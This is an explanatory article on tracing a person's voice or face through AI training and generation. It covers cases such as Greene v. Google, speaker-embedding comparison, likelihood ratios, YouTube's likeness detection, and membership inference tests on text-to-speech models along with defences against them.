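# Tracing a Person's Voice or Face Through AI Training and Generation

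## What it means to trace a person's voice or face

Generative AI systems can produce speech in a particular person's voice and pictures of their face. A likeness is a person's recognisable voice or face, whether recorded or synthesised. Tracing it means establishing whether recordings or photographs of that person helped to train a model or shaped something the model produced. The methods come from speaker recognition, privacy research, watermarking and cryptography. They are meant to recover provenance, the history of where data or an output came from and what happened to it on the way.

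In BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*, Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, describes the kind of discovery that leads people to look for these methods. In 2021 she made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech technology company, which she understood were for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later a friend sent her a link to the company's website, where she found "Iona", a synthetic Scottish voice. ScotRail, the train operator, later put Iona on its trains. Potter was "absolutely certain" that the voice was hers. ReadSpeaker said it had already addressed her concerns several times, and ScotRail called the matter a dispute between her and the company. *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025) reported that by December 2025 ScotRail had a new synthetic announcer with the voice of one of its employees.

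Potter knew that she had recorded for the company selling the voice. Shen Anyu, a Chinese narrator of short videos, does not know which recordings were used, because any of the thousands of film and television commentaries he has voiced could have supplied the audio. He now hears himself from a pancake stall and a passing cyclist's phone. In *AI“偷”走我的声音* (赖 and 张, 2026), he says he knows the voice is his but can hardly prove it. His lawyer, Ren Xiangyu, explains in the same piece that many clients can plainly hear the similarity, but that it is much harder to show how someone obtained the recordings, trained on them and generated the new speech.

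### Four separate questions

"That is my voice" bundles together several claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

Whether a person's voice was in the training data is a question about the model's history, so the answer doesn't change with what the model later produces. Someone might ask whether the developer used any recording of that person, or whether the developer used one specific recording.

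Whether her recordings shaped this output is a question of cause and effect. Would the audio sound different if the developer had left her recordings out, or if the user had supplied a different clip?

Tracing a person's voice or face includes finding out whether an AI system made the output and, if so, which one. A human mimic can also sound like the person, and several companies may sell similar voices.

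Whether an output resembles a person enough to matter depends partly on listeners and partly on local law. *Is This Real?* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the US right of publicity, which covers unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, likeness or voice. A Tokyo court reached a comparable position in September 2026, in anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda's case over a TikTok account. According to AsiaOne's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026), the defendant argued that the AI voice sounded like Tsuda's but was not his, but the judge treated the deliberate exploitation of the voice's commercial appeal as an infringement. A lawyer told BBC News that image and voice had no such protection in Britain, and Potter turned instead to data protection law, where the issue is what a company did with her recordings.

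Lawsuits divide along the same lines. David Greene, a former radio host, is suing Google over a synthetic voice in its NotebookLM product (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Book narrators are suing over the use of their voices in AI development (MediaPost, 2026, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*).

### Three routes into an output

A likeness can arrive through pretraining, through fine-tuning or through a reference clip.

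Pretraining is the first, general stage of training on a very large corpus. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists more than 5 million hours of speech for one family of text-to-speech models. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, used 6.1 million hours from public and private collections. A narrator with a hundred hours of audiobooks in a corpus of that size would account for one hour in 61,000, and the developer may not know she is there. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe a Turkish system whose real training speech came from YouTube and was sorted into 19,969 "speaker clusters". A cluster is a group of clips that seem to share a speaker, but it doesn't include the speaker's name.

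Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often to reproduce particular voices or faces. Fine-tuning Alania-2 on a voice takes one to five minutes of the person's speech and about two minutes of computing on a single processor. This produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system loads when a customer asks for that voice.

A reference clip is a recording or photograph that a user gives the model at the moment of generation. The model imitates the person in it without any change to its weights. Qwen3-TTS needs three seconds of speech. Saygili and colleagues compared fine-tuning with cloning from a reference clip on the same four speakers. Fine-tuned clones were closer to the real speaker, scoring 0.77 for similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but clones made from a reference clip still scored 0.65.

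People who suspect a leak often overlook public videos as a possible source. Zhao Yunfei, another Chinese narrator, at first thought a former client had passed on her recordings, because she believed that copying a voice took large amounts of clean audio. A speech specialist interviewed in *配音员被AI“偷走”声音之后* (黄, 2026) recalled that his team once needed a week of recording to synthesise a celebrity's voice, whereas one sentence is now enough, so any public video of her speaking could have been the source.

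The answers to the four questions therefore come apart in practice.

| What happened | Her recordings in the training data? | Did they shape this output? | Does it sound like her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user supplied a clip of her to a model that never trained on her | No | Yes, through the clip | Yes |
| A huge corpus included her audiobooks, and the output imitates someone else | Yes | Very slightly, if at all | No |
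| A developer fine-tuned a model on her studio sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user described a voice in words, and the result happens to match hers | No | No | Yes |
| A human impressionist read the lines | No model involved | No | Yes |

Qwen3-TTS and Alania-2 can both invent a voice from a written description, and that voice could resemble a living person's by coincidence. For their training data, Saygili and colleagues wrote 5,000 such descriptions and kept 2,752 voices after discarding near-duplicates. This filter compared the invented voices only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them is close to a living person's.

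Alania-2 also makes it harder to say whose voice is "in the training data". Synthetic speech from a larger model, VoxCPM2, makes up 90% of what it trained on, and its developers acknowledge that it inherits that model's speech rhythms and flaws. Someone whose recordings trained VoxCPM2 could have left a faint trace in Alania-2 even if its dataset contains none of their own speech.

### How the generators use recordings and photographs

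Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, write a modern text-to-speech model as a function:

generated speech = F(text, reference clip; θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining and fine-tuning change θ, but supplying a reference clip as input alongside the text does not.

Training works by reconstruction. In ZONOS3-Mini, a separate program called a codec first turns each second of sound into 15 frames of ten codes, and each code has one of 4,096 possible values. Ten seconds of speech become 1,500 codes. The model receives the transcript of a passage and a reference clip of the same speaker from elsewhere in the same recording, and must predict the passage's codes. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring it closer to the right answer. Clark and colleagues ran through their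 whole corpus ten times, leaving out the reference clip in a tenth of the examples so that the model could also generate speech without one.

The correct answer in these exercises is almost always in the same voice as the clip. The model therefore learns a general ability to reproduce a clip's voice saying new words, even when the speaker is not in the corpus. This is the main obstacle to tracing a voice by listening, because a model given a clip of Potter will imitate her whether or not it trained on her.

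*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes two ways of giving Qwen3-TTS a clip of someone's voice. By default, the model takes the audio and its transcript and continues in the same voice. Alternatively, it takes only a short numerical summary of the speaker and needs no transcript. The full audio includes rhythm, intonation and the sound of the room as well as the speaker's identity, so an output made from it could in principle preserve traces of that specific recording.

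Image generators mostly rely on diffusion. During training, the procedure takes a captioned photograph and mixes in random noise:

noisy image = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values preserve less of the photograph. The model receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction errors over many images and noise levels. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the user's prompt to guide each step.

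The same three routes exist for faces. If many captions in the training data name a film star, a prompt can call up that face by name. A private person with two holiday photographs in the data contributes to the model's general ability with faces, but a prompt usually can't call up her face by name. Fine-tuning on a few pictures can tie a new face to a chosen word. When someone supplies a reference photograph, a second network commonly condenses the face into numbers, which the generator uses alongside the prompt.

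Speech and image systems are not strictly separate. Alania-2 produces audio with a diffusion component, and *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that a model that generates video with sound could clone voices from a short recording after fairly brief fine-tuning and the addition of one small layer. A generator that cannot yet imitate a given person may therefore need little further work to do so.

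### Embeddings, thresholds and errors

An embedding summarizes a voice or face as a list of numbers, which a neural network computes from a recording or photograph. ZONOS3-Mini's speaker embedding has 192 numbers. Developers train such networks so that two recordings of one person give lists pointing in nearly the same direction, and recordings of different people give lists pointing in different directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

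Similarity scores from different networks are not comparable, and even scores from the same network vary with speaking style. Saygili and colleagues found that telling one of their synthetic voices to change style lowered its similarity to its own plain reading from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. A clone can also score higher than a genuine recording of the same person. On a scale of 0 to 100, ZONOS3-Mini's clones averaged 81.2 against the reference clip, while other genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8, although genuine recordings scored slightly higher than clones on audio recorded in uncontrolled conditions. Clark and colleagues had trained the model partly to raise this score, but its clones already averaged 79.8 before that training.

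A system needs a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Before Alania-2 fine-tunes on a voice, the customer must read a random sentence aloud, and the reading must score at least 0.45 against the uploaded recordings. The developers estimate that this check rejects 0.5% of genuine speakers and accepts 0.45% of impostors. They had 2,460 impostor pairs, so the impostor rate represents about eleven errors. The rate for genuine speakers is a rough estimate at best, because they had only 84 genuine pairs and 0.5% of 84 is less than one.

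The same arithmetic applies to membership inference, a test that uses a model's behaviour to judge whether particular data was in its training set. Suppose the test scores five people who were in the training set (members) at 0.82, 0.74, 0.69, 0.58 and 0.51, and five who were not at 0.71, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.38. With a threshold of 0.60, it correctly identifies three of the five members, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.72 removes the false positive, but the test then also misses the member who scored 0.69.

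AUC summarises a test across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, the member scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84.

That result is weak evidence that any one accusation is sound. Suppose 1,000 narrators each run the test on a model trained on ten of them. At the 0.60 threshold, with the rates above, the test would correctly flag six narrators and wrongly flag 198. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of real members a test finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. Cai and colleagues give most weight to results at such low false positive rates.

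How much a test can achieve also depends on access. An outsider typically has black-box access: she can send a model inputs and examine its outputs but has neither the weights nor the training data. In Cai and colleagues' setting, she chooses both the text and the reference clip. A person-level test, which looks for any data from a given speaker, requires only some recordings of that speaker, while a record-level test requires the exact recording and its transcript. If a service accepts only typed text, as an announcer voice might, she can't run any test that depends on supplying a clip.

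### Which method addresses which question

Comparing an output with genuine recordings or photographs, by ear, by eye or by embedding, tests how closely it resembles the person. Membership inference tests whether particular recordings or photographs were in the training data. A data mark serves the same purpose. It is a hidden signal that someone adds to recordings or photographs before release, in the hope that it will show up in models trained on them. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. An output watermark, a hidden signal that a generator adds to what it produces, can show that a file came from that generator. Content credentials, a cryptographically signed record attached to a file, can show who or what made and edited it, unless someone has removed the record.

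## Comparing an output with the person it resembles

Most disputes start when someone recognises a voice or face. Comparison software scores the resemblance. For a voice, an analyst gathers genuine recordings of the person and samples of the disputed output, cuts out silence, music and other speakers, and computes an embedding for each clip. The analyst then averages the embeddings in each set, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two averages. A score above a threshold counts as a match. Face comparison works the same way, except that the software must first find the face in each picture, then scale and rotate it so that the eyes are in a standard position.

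Speaker comparison can be quite accurate on ordinary human speech. Alania-2's identity check, for example, has estimated error rates of about half a percent. These rates hold only for recordings like those used to estimate them, because a phone line or background music can shift the scores.

Error rates for human impostors also don't carry over to synthetic speech. ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored higher, on average, than genuine recordings of the same speakers, so a threshold low enough to accept a typical genuine recording would also accept a typical clone. If the question is whether the person actually spoke the words, a system with an error rate below 1% for human impostors could easily have one above 50% for clones.

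How the developer made the voice also can't be determined from a high score. With Alania-2, a change of speaking style could lower the score by more than the average gap between fine-tuned clones and clones made from a reference clip, so a single score could come from either method. A low score doesn't rule out training on the person's voice, because a model trained on someone can still speak in other voices.

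### Likelihood ratios and the number of candidates

With a threshold, a score barely above the line counts the same as one far above it. Forensic examiners can keep that information by reporting a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if this person is the source ÷ probability of the evidence if someone else is the source

To estimate the likelihood ratio, an examiner needs many pairs of recordings from the same speaker and many from different speakers, all made in conditions close to those of the case. Suppose that 12% of the same-speaker pairs and 0.1% of the different-speaker pairs score between 0.65 and 0.70. A score in that range is 120 times as probable if the person is the source as it is if someone else is. Between 0.45 and 0.50, the shares might be 4% and 0.4%, which gives a ratio of 10. An examiner who used a threshold of 0.45 would report both results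 as matches, without showing that the first is much stronger evidence.

A likelihood ratio of 120 doesn't mean that the person is 120 times as likely as not to be the source. It has to be combined with whatever was known before the comparison:

odds after the comparison = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds, before testing, that a particular person is the source depend heavily on how many other people could be. A test that correctly matches the true source 95% of the time and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95, for a match. If it is run on 10,000 equally likely candidates, one of whom is the source, it will flag about 100 of the other 9,999 and probably the source too. Each person flagged therefore has roughly a 1% chance of being the source.

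| Equally likely candidates | Expected false matches | Chance that a flagged person is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Gayanne Potter is probably near the top of this table, because she had recorded for the company that sold the disputed voice and only a limited number of Scottish women can have done that. Someone whose only connection with a product is that it sounds like them is near the bottom.

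The examiner also has to decide who counts as "someone else." If a developer might have hired an actor to sound like a warm, conversational radio presenter, the right comparison is with actors of that kind. If the test wrongly matches 10% of these actors instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio for a match drops from 95 to 9.5, even though the score and the recordings are the same.

### Greene v. Google

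David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the US public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a podcast with one male and one female synthetic host. Journalists and users told Greene that the male host sounded like him. His lawyers, Boies Schiller Flexner, sued in a California state court on 23 January 2026, and their *Complaint* (2026) sets out the evidence.

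Some of the evidence comes from listeners. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, gave the product interviews in Spanish and got back a voice that "sounded eerily like former 'Morning Edition' host David Greene". This is useful evidence because the writer named Greene without prompting from his lawyers. The lawyers also quote a travel technology site that heard the "cadence of your typical NPR explainer". That reviewer didn't name Greene in the quoted passage, and the remark fits a generic public radio manner just as well as his.

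Greene then went to a forensic software company, which his lawyers don't name. It compared the synthetic host with recordings from *Morning Edition* and from *Left, Right & Center*, a political podcast he now hosts. The company reported a "confidence rating" of 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. It treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

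The rating may be a cosine similarity multiplied by 100, since cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and the company used it to compare the host with other NPR presenters. In that case, the embeddings of the two voices point 53 to 58 degrees apart. The scale includes negative values, so 53% isn't a probability and doesn't mean slightly better than even odds. Converting the scale to run from 0 to 100 would turn the same result into 76.5–80%, which sounds much stronger but contains no new information. Interpreting the rating would require knowing how often recordings of the same speaker score in this range and how often recordings of two different speakers do. The lawyers' account of the test includes neither frequency.

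As a control, the company compared the synthetic host with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity, which makes it less likely that the score merely reflects an NPR house style. The control doesn't cover the many male broadcasters and voice actors outside NPR.

The way Greene became a candidate also makes the score weaker evidence that Google used his recordings. Millions of people have used NotebookLM, and each could compare its host with every presenter they had ever heard, so someone was likely to find a resemblance to somebody. Greene went to the company because listeners had already picked him out, so a fairly high score was to be expected whether or not Google had used his recordings. Nobody should multiply the score and the listeners' reactions together as if they were independent pieces of evidence, because both measure resemblance.

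The company's chief executive nevertheless went further than "same speaker" and gave a "confident opinion" that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. To connect the resemblance to training, Greene's lawyers argue that his voice, including his mannerisms, could not appear in the podcasts unless it had been in the training data. This is wrong as a general claim, because a reference clip, a coincidence or training on a similar-sounding actor could produce the same result.

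Boies Schiller Flexner make a better argument elsewhere in the complaint, based on Greene's fame, the closeness of the match and Google's ability to capture radio and podcast streams. Fame and access make it more likely, even before the voices are compared, that Google trained on Greene's voice. Google could plausibly have had thousands of hours of him, but the same is true of every other well-known broadcaster.

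Google says it hired a professional voice actor, according to *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* (Vondran, 2026). If so, the most informative test would compare the synthetic host's voice with recordings of both the actor and Greene. A much closer match to the actor than to Greene would support Google's account of where the voice came from, but it would not show whether Google had asked the actor to sound like Greene or whether Greene's broadcasts were also in the pretraining data.

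Greene's lawyers also uploaded two excerpts from his podcast to NotebookLM and filed the synthetic hosts' discussion of them alongside the original audio. Uploading documents unrelated to Greene would have been a better test, because listeners would not have heard both voices discussing the same subjects, and nobody could have suggested that the uploaded audio influenced the output.

### Why Greene may not have to prove training

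Greene's four claims all arise under state law. Two rest on the right of publicity, one on unfair competition and one on unjust enrichment. Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026, arguing that the claims actually concerned the copying of Greene's recordings, which federal copyright law governs. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court on 23 July (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). He held that the claims concerned the product's output, a voice that allegedly imitates Greene's, rather than what Google had put into the model.

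Breyer relied on *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1988 federal appeals court decision. Ford wanted a Bette Midler song for a commercial. Ford had a licence for the song, but Midler declined to take part, so the company hired another singer and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The court found that copyright doesn't cover a voice, which is "more personal than any work of authorship", and that Midler could still object to the imitation. Google argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic. Breyer replied that the decision concerned the imitation of voices in general.

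Midler did not have to show that Ford had copied her recordings into the commercial, because another woman did all the singing. By the same reasoning, Greene could win even if Google never trained on any of his audio. His lawyers drafted the complaint with this in mind. After describing how Google allegedly trained on his broadcasts, they add that Google deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used".

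Relying on how the model was trained could even weaken this kind of case. Breyer contrasted Greene's claims with an earlier case in which a singer objected to the use of a sample from her recording and copyright law displaced her claim. He also noted that federal copyright law would displace Greene's unfair competition claim if it rested on the copying itself.

Evidence about training may still matter because California's publicity statute generally requires that the defendant knowingly used the person's voice. Vondran expects Greene's side to look for evidence of knowledge in internal messages, the instructions to the actor, the criteria for choosing a voice and the training records. A folder of Greene's broadcasts in a fine-tuning dataset would be strong evidence. So would an email asking the actor to sound like him, even if there was no training on Greene. Greene will probably also have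 to show that listeners identify the voice as his in particular, and surveys or expert comparisons could help him do so.

The July order decided only which court should hear the case. Coats reported that in October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint would not be a valid legal claim even if everything in it were true. Google now has to answer the allegations. Neither ruling established that the host imitates Greene or that Google trained on his voice.

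### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube compares faces on a far larger scale, to find videos rather than to determine where they came from. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a system that YouTube built with the talent agency Creative Artists Agency. The system opened to creators in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme in October 2025 and to all creators aged 18 and over in May 2026, although some countries still don't have it.

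To enrol, a person submits a government photo ID and a short selfie video, and verification can take up to five days. YouTube says it builds a template of the person's face from the selfie video and from videos on the person's own channel. The system then checks each new upload once, but not older videos, for faces that match an enrolled template and seem to be altered or AI-generated. To do this, it has to detect every face in an upload, but YouTube says it can identify only enrolled people and immediately discards the data on everyone else.

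Voice matching is newer than face matching, and YouTube announced only in September 2026 that it would add speaking voices to its likeness detection. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. In October, Stout wrote in *Made on YouTube 2026* that the feature was due later in the year. YouTube's enrolment terms already let it process the audio in a creator's own videos for this purpose, and it may ask for a separate voice sample. If speech only helps to confirm a face match, the addition may do little for narrators such as Shen Anyu, who usually speaks without showing his face.

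Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube began rolling out a separate tool for singers on 4 December. It scans for AI-generated imitations of a participating artist's singing voice, and the artist can request a video's removal or leave it up. Flynn (2026) notes in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists can't yet earn money from the videos the tool finds, although they can with Content ID, YouTube's older system for matching copyrighted recordings.

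When the face tool finds a match, the video goes into a review queue. The enrolled person can file a privacy complaint, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online. YouTube doesn't grant every request and makes allowances for parody and satire. Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely but doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel.

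*YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds on which uploaders can dispute a claim. On two of them, the uploader accepts that the video imitates the person but argues that the person consented or that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest. On the other two, the uploader argues that the detection was wrong, either because the person doesn't appear in the video, which would make it a false match, or because the footage is genuine. YouTube warns enrolled creators to expect the second kind of error, because the tool may flag real clips of them that other channels have reposted.

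No one outside the company knows how often either error happens. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* called the tool more useful as an alert system than as a complete answer until YouTube publishes more about accuracy, false positives and removals. Rijo found no figures on how many disputes succeed. A large search can produce false matches even at a low error rate, which suggests why human review is necessary. If a million people enrolled and the matcher wrongly paired one face in a million with any given template, each unrelated face in a new upload would produce one false match on average, unless the check for AI alteration removed it.

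Even a correct match can't show what a model was trained on. The uploader might have pasted the person's face onto real footage, given a generator a single photograph, or fine-tuned a model on hundreds of pictures, and all three videos could appear in the same queue. An empty queue is weak evidence that no fakes exist, since the tool doesn't check older uploads or other websites and misses some new videos. YouTube asks people to manually report any fakes they find that the tool missed.

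## Testing whether a voice was in the training data

A good text-to-speech model will copy the voice in almost any clip it receives, so a close resemblance doesn't show that the model was trained on that person's recordings. Membership inference checks whether the copy is unusually close. If the model copies people it trained on slightly better than everyone else, an unusually close copy is evidence that the developer used that person's recordings.

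### Why training leaves a trace

Much of what a model learns in training applies to all speech, but some of it applies only to the training recordings, such as the way one speaker holds a vowel or where she paused in one sentence. Researchers call learning these details overfitting. Overfitting increases when training repeats a recording many times and when the training set is small. As a result, a model's error is usually a little lower on its training recordings than on new ones of the same kind.

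Anyone with the weights can measure that error directly, but an outsider with black-box access has to judge how faithfully the model reproduces a recording. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a model, only one of which had trained on a certain recording. Given the recording and its transcript, both versions produced the right words in a similar voice. The version that had trained on the recording also reproduced its fine pattern of harmonics and resonances, while the other version's output was smoother and more generic.

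### The speaker-level test

The test that Cai and colleagues published in September 2026 has a speaker-level version, which looks for any data from a given person. The auditor might be a narrator who suspects that a company fine-tuned a model on her audiobooks. She needs a few recordings of herself, three in most of the experiments, and the developer need not have used those particular ones. She then takes four steps:

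1. She gives the model one of her clips as the reference clip and the clip's own transcript as the text, so that the model tries to reproduce the recording. She does this for every clip, and repeats each query five times because the output varies from run to run.
2. She joins her original clips end to end into one long recording, and does the same with the model's outputs.
3. She runs both long recordings through a speaker verification network, which produces an embedding of each.
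4. She computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A score above a threshold counts as a sign of training.

Speaker verification networks do poorly on short clips, so joining the clips works better than averaging their separate embeddings. For XTTS-v2, one of the three models in the study, joining raised the AUC from 0.772 to 0.841. The choice of embedding matters even more. On another model, CosyVoice2, the test reached an AUC of 0.980 with the speaker embedding, but at most 0.629 with either of two older, simpler descriptions of the sound spectrum.

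Cai and colleagues also tried giving the model half a clip, adding noise to the clip, and replacing half the important words in the transcript with similar-sounding words. None of these queries worked better than the complete clip with its exact transcript. A complete clip helps the model imitate anyone, but it helps more with recordings from the training set. In one comparison of individual recordings, using the whole clip instead of half roughly doubled the average gap between recordings in the training set and those outside it, from 0.010 to 0.019 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

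The gaps at speaker level are also small. For CosyVoice2, male speakers in the training data scored on average 0.041 higher than male speakers outside it, and the gap for female speakers was 0.034. A narrator who gets a score of 0.85 therefore can't interpret it on its own. She needs to compare it with scores from similar speakers who were recorded in similar conditions and are known not to be in the training data.

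### The record-level test and shadow models

The record-level version checks whether one exact recording was in the training data. Speaker embeddings are less suited to this because developers design them to ignore the words and rhythm that distinguish one person's recordings from each other. Cai and colleagues instead used WavLM, a general speech network that represents each frame, or brief slice of sound, at 24 levels of processing.

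The generated speech rarely has the same timing as the original, so the hundredth frame might fall in a vowel in one and a pause in the other. Dynamic time warping stretches and squeezes the generated speech to find the best match between frames while keeping them in order. This gives the auditor 24 similarity values for each frame of the original, one from each level. On CosyVoice2, the test reached an AUC of 0.896 with this alignment, 0.697 when the researchers just stretched the whole output to the right length, and close to chance with no alignment.

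A small neural network takes the similarity values in order and combines them into a single score. It can learn, for example, that a long run of close matches is stronger evidence than a few scattered ones. To learn this, it needs examples for which the answer is known. The auditor can't get those from the developer's model, so she trains a stand-in, called a shadow model, to provide them. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) trace shadow models to a 2017 paper by Reza Shokri and three colleagues, the first on membership inference.

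In Cai and colleagues' version, the auditor takes the same public model that the developer started from and fine-tunes it on other speakers. She queries this shadow model with recordings she used in the fine-tuning and recordings she left out, and trains the small network to tell the two groups apart. She can then apply the network to the developer's model. Unlike the speaker-level test, this method requires her to know which public model the developer started from.

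### What the experiments found

Cai and colleagues tested CosyVoice2, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, three widely used text-to-speech models with different designs. They took recordings from VCTK, which has 44 hours of read English from 110 speakers, and British Dialect, which has 31 hours from 120 speakers. From each collection, they drew two separate groups of 50 speakers, one for the model under test and one for the shadow model. They fine-tuned each model on some speakers in its group and held out the others. They used 5,000 recordings for fine-tuning on VCTK and 3,000 on British Dialect.

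The lowest speaker-level AUC was 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK. On British Dialect, CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS came close to 1.0, perhaps because more distinctive accents leave a clearer trace. Record-level AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The two tests differed more at a 1% false positive rate. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, the speaker-level test found 85% of members at that rate, and the record-level test found 28%.

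The record-level test does more than recognise speakers who appear in the training data. In one experiment, every non-member recording came from a speaker with other recordings in the training data, and the test still did about as well at low false positive rates.

More recordings of the speaker improve the test, up to a point. With one recording, the speaker-level AUC was about 0.87 and the test found about 47% of members at a 1% false positive rate. With three, it found about 82%. The gains levelled off at seven to nine recordings, where the AUC was near 1.0 and the test found about 95% of members. Most people who have ever published a video or podcast could supply that many clips.

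The results reported at a 1% false-positive rate are a weak guide to how many people the test would wrongly flag among thousands. Each experiment had fewer than 50 non-member speakers, so wrongly flagging even one person would give a rate above 2%. The researchers must therefore have either scored several sets of clips per speaker or used a threshold that flagged no non-members.

#### Which part of the model carries the voice

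In CosyVoice2, a language model turns text into a sequence of audio codes, and a decoder then turns the codes into a description of the sound. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned these two stages separately to see which one provided evidence that a voice was in the training data.

Fine-tuning only the decoder left the speaker-level test almost as accurate as fine-tuning everything, but fine-tuning only the language model cut the test's AUC to 0.728. The record-level test showed the opposite pattern, with an AUC of 0.818 after fine-tuning only the language model and 0.685 after fine-tuning only the decoder. A likely explanation is that the decoder stores what a person sounds like, while the language model stores the timing and intonation of particular sentences.

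This may also explain why XTTS-v2 had the lowest speaker-level scores, since its standard fine-tuning procedure doesn't directly adjust the decoder. A person could have hours of recordings in the fine-tuning data and still get an unremarkable score because of which weights the developer chose to adjust.

#### Whose recordings are easier to detect

On CosyVoice2, the speaker-level test identified 88% of male members and 83% of female members at a 1% false positive rate. Cai and colleagues suggest that women's voices vary more acoustically, which makes the scores of members and non-members overlap more. Earlier research also found women harder to tell apart in speaker recognition. Cai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their study had too few speakers to show that the five-percentage-point difference would hold elsewhere.

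The content of a recording matters more for the record-level test. Its AUC was 0.943 for recordings with less than 20% silence and 0.748 for those with more than 60%. Longer recordings and those with more high-frequency sound were also easier to detect. The test might therefore detect that a narrator's brisk advertisement was in a model's training data but miss her slow meditation track.

### Defences and differentially private training

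A company might weaken the test, on purpose or by accident, by stopping fine-tuning early, adding noise to the clips that users upload, or using only the beginning of each clip. The table shows the results for CosyVoice2 on VCTK with each of these measures and with none. "Found" is the true positive rate at 1% false positives.

| Measure | Speaker-level AUC | Found | Record-level AUC | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
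| None | 0.980 | 85.3% | 0.896 | 28.1% |
| Early stopping | 0.900 | 54.3% | 0.748 | 3.6% |
| Audible noise added to the clip | 0.923 | 55.9% | 0.808 | 12.6% |
| First half of the clip only | 0.878 | 49.0% | 0.746 | 10.0% |
| First fifth of the clip only | 0.695 | 2.4% | 0.657 | 6.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.543 | 1.5% | 0.534 | 0.6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | 0.533 | 0.8% | 0.518 | 1.0% |

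Stopping training early weakens the record-level test most, because the model learns a speaker's identity before the details of single recordings. The speaker-level AUC was already 0.789 after 2,500 training steps. Cutting each clip to a fifth of its length nearly defeats the speaker-level test, but it would also make the product worse at cloning voices.

Differentially private training limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method computes the change in the weights from each example, shrinks any change above a fixed size down to that size, and adds random noise to the total. Adding or removing one example can then multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

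That factor is about 55 for ε = 4 and about 22,000 for ε = 10, so neither formal guarantee is strict. Each guarantee also normally covers a single training example, while a speaker may have contributed hundreds. The noise still brought both tests close to chance, but a better test might succeed at the same settings. Cai and colleagues warn that training with such noise usually reduces speech quality somewhat.

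For the narrator, then, a low score has at least two explanations. The company may never have used her recordings, or it may have used them with a training method that hides individual contributions.

### From a few speakers to millions of hours

VCTK recordings average less than four seconds, so the 5,000 used for fine-tuning total about five hours, with more than 100 recordings per speaker. Qwen3-TTS was trained on about a million times as much speech. Cai and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so a person can't use their results to determine whether her voice was in a pretraining corpus. CosyVoice2 was pretrained on a large in-house collection, which could have included people counted as non-members in the experiment.

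Members and non-members also came from the same corpus in each experiment, which made the comparison fair because everyone had read similar material in similar conditions. A real auditor may have only podcasts and phone videos of herself, but studio recordings of the speakers she compares herself with. The difference in microphones could then raise or lower her score, whether or not her voice was in the training data.

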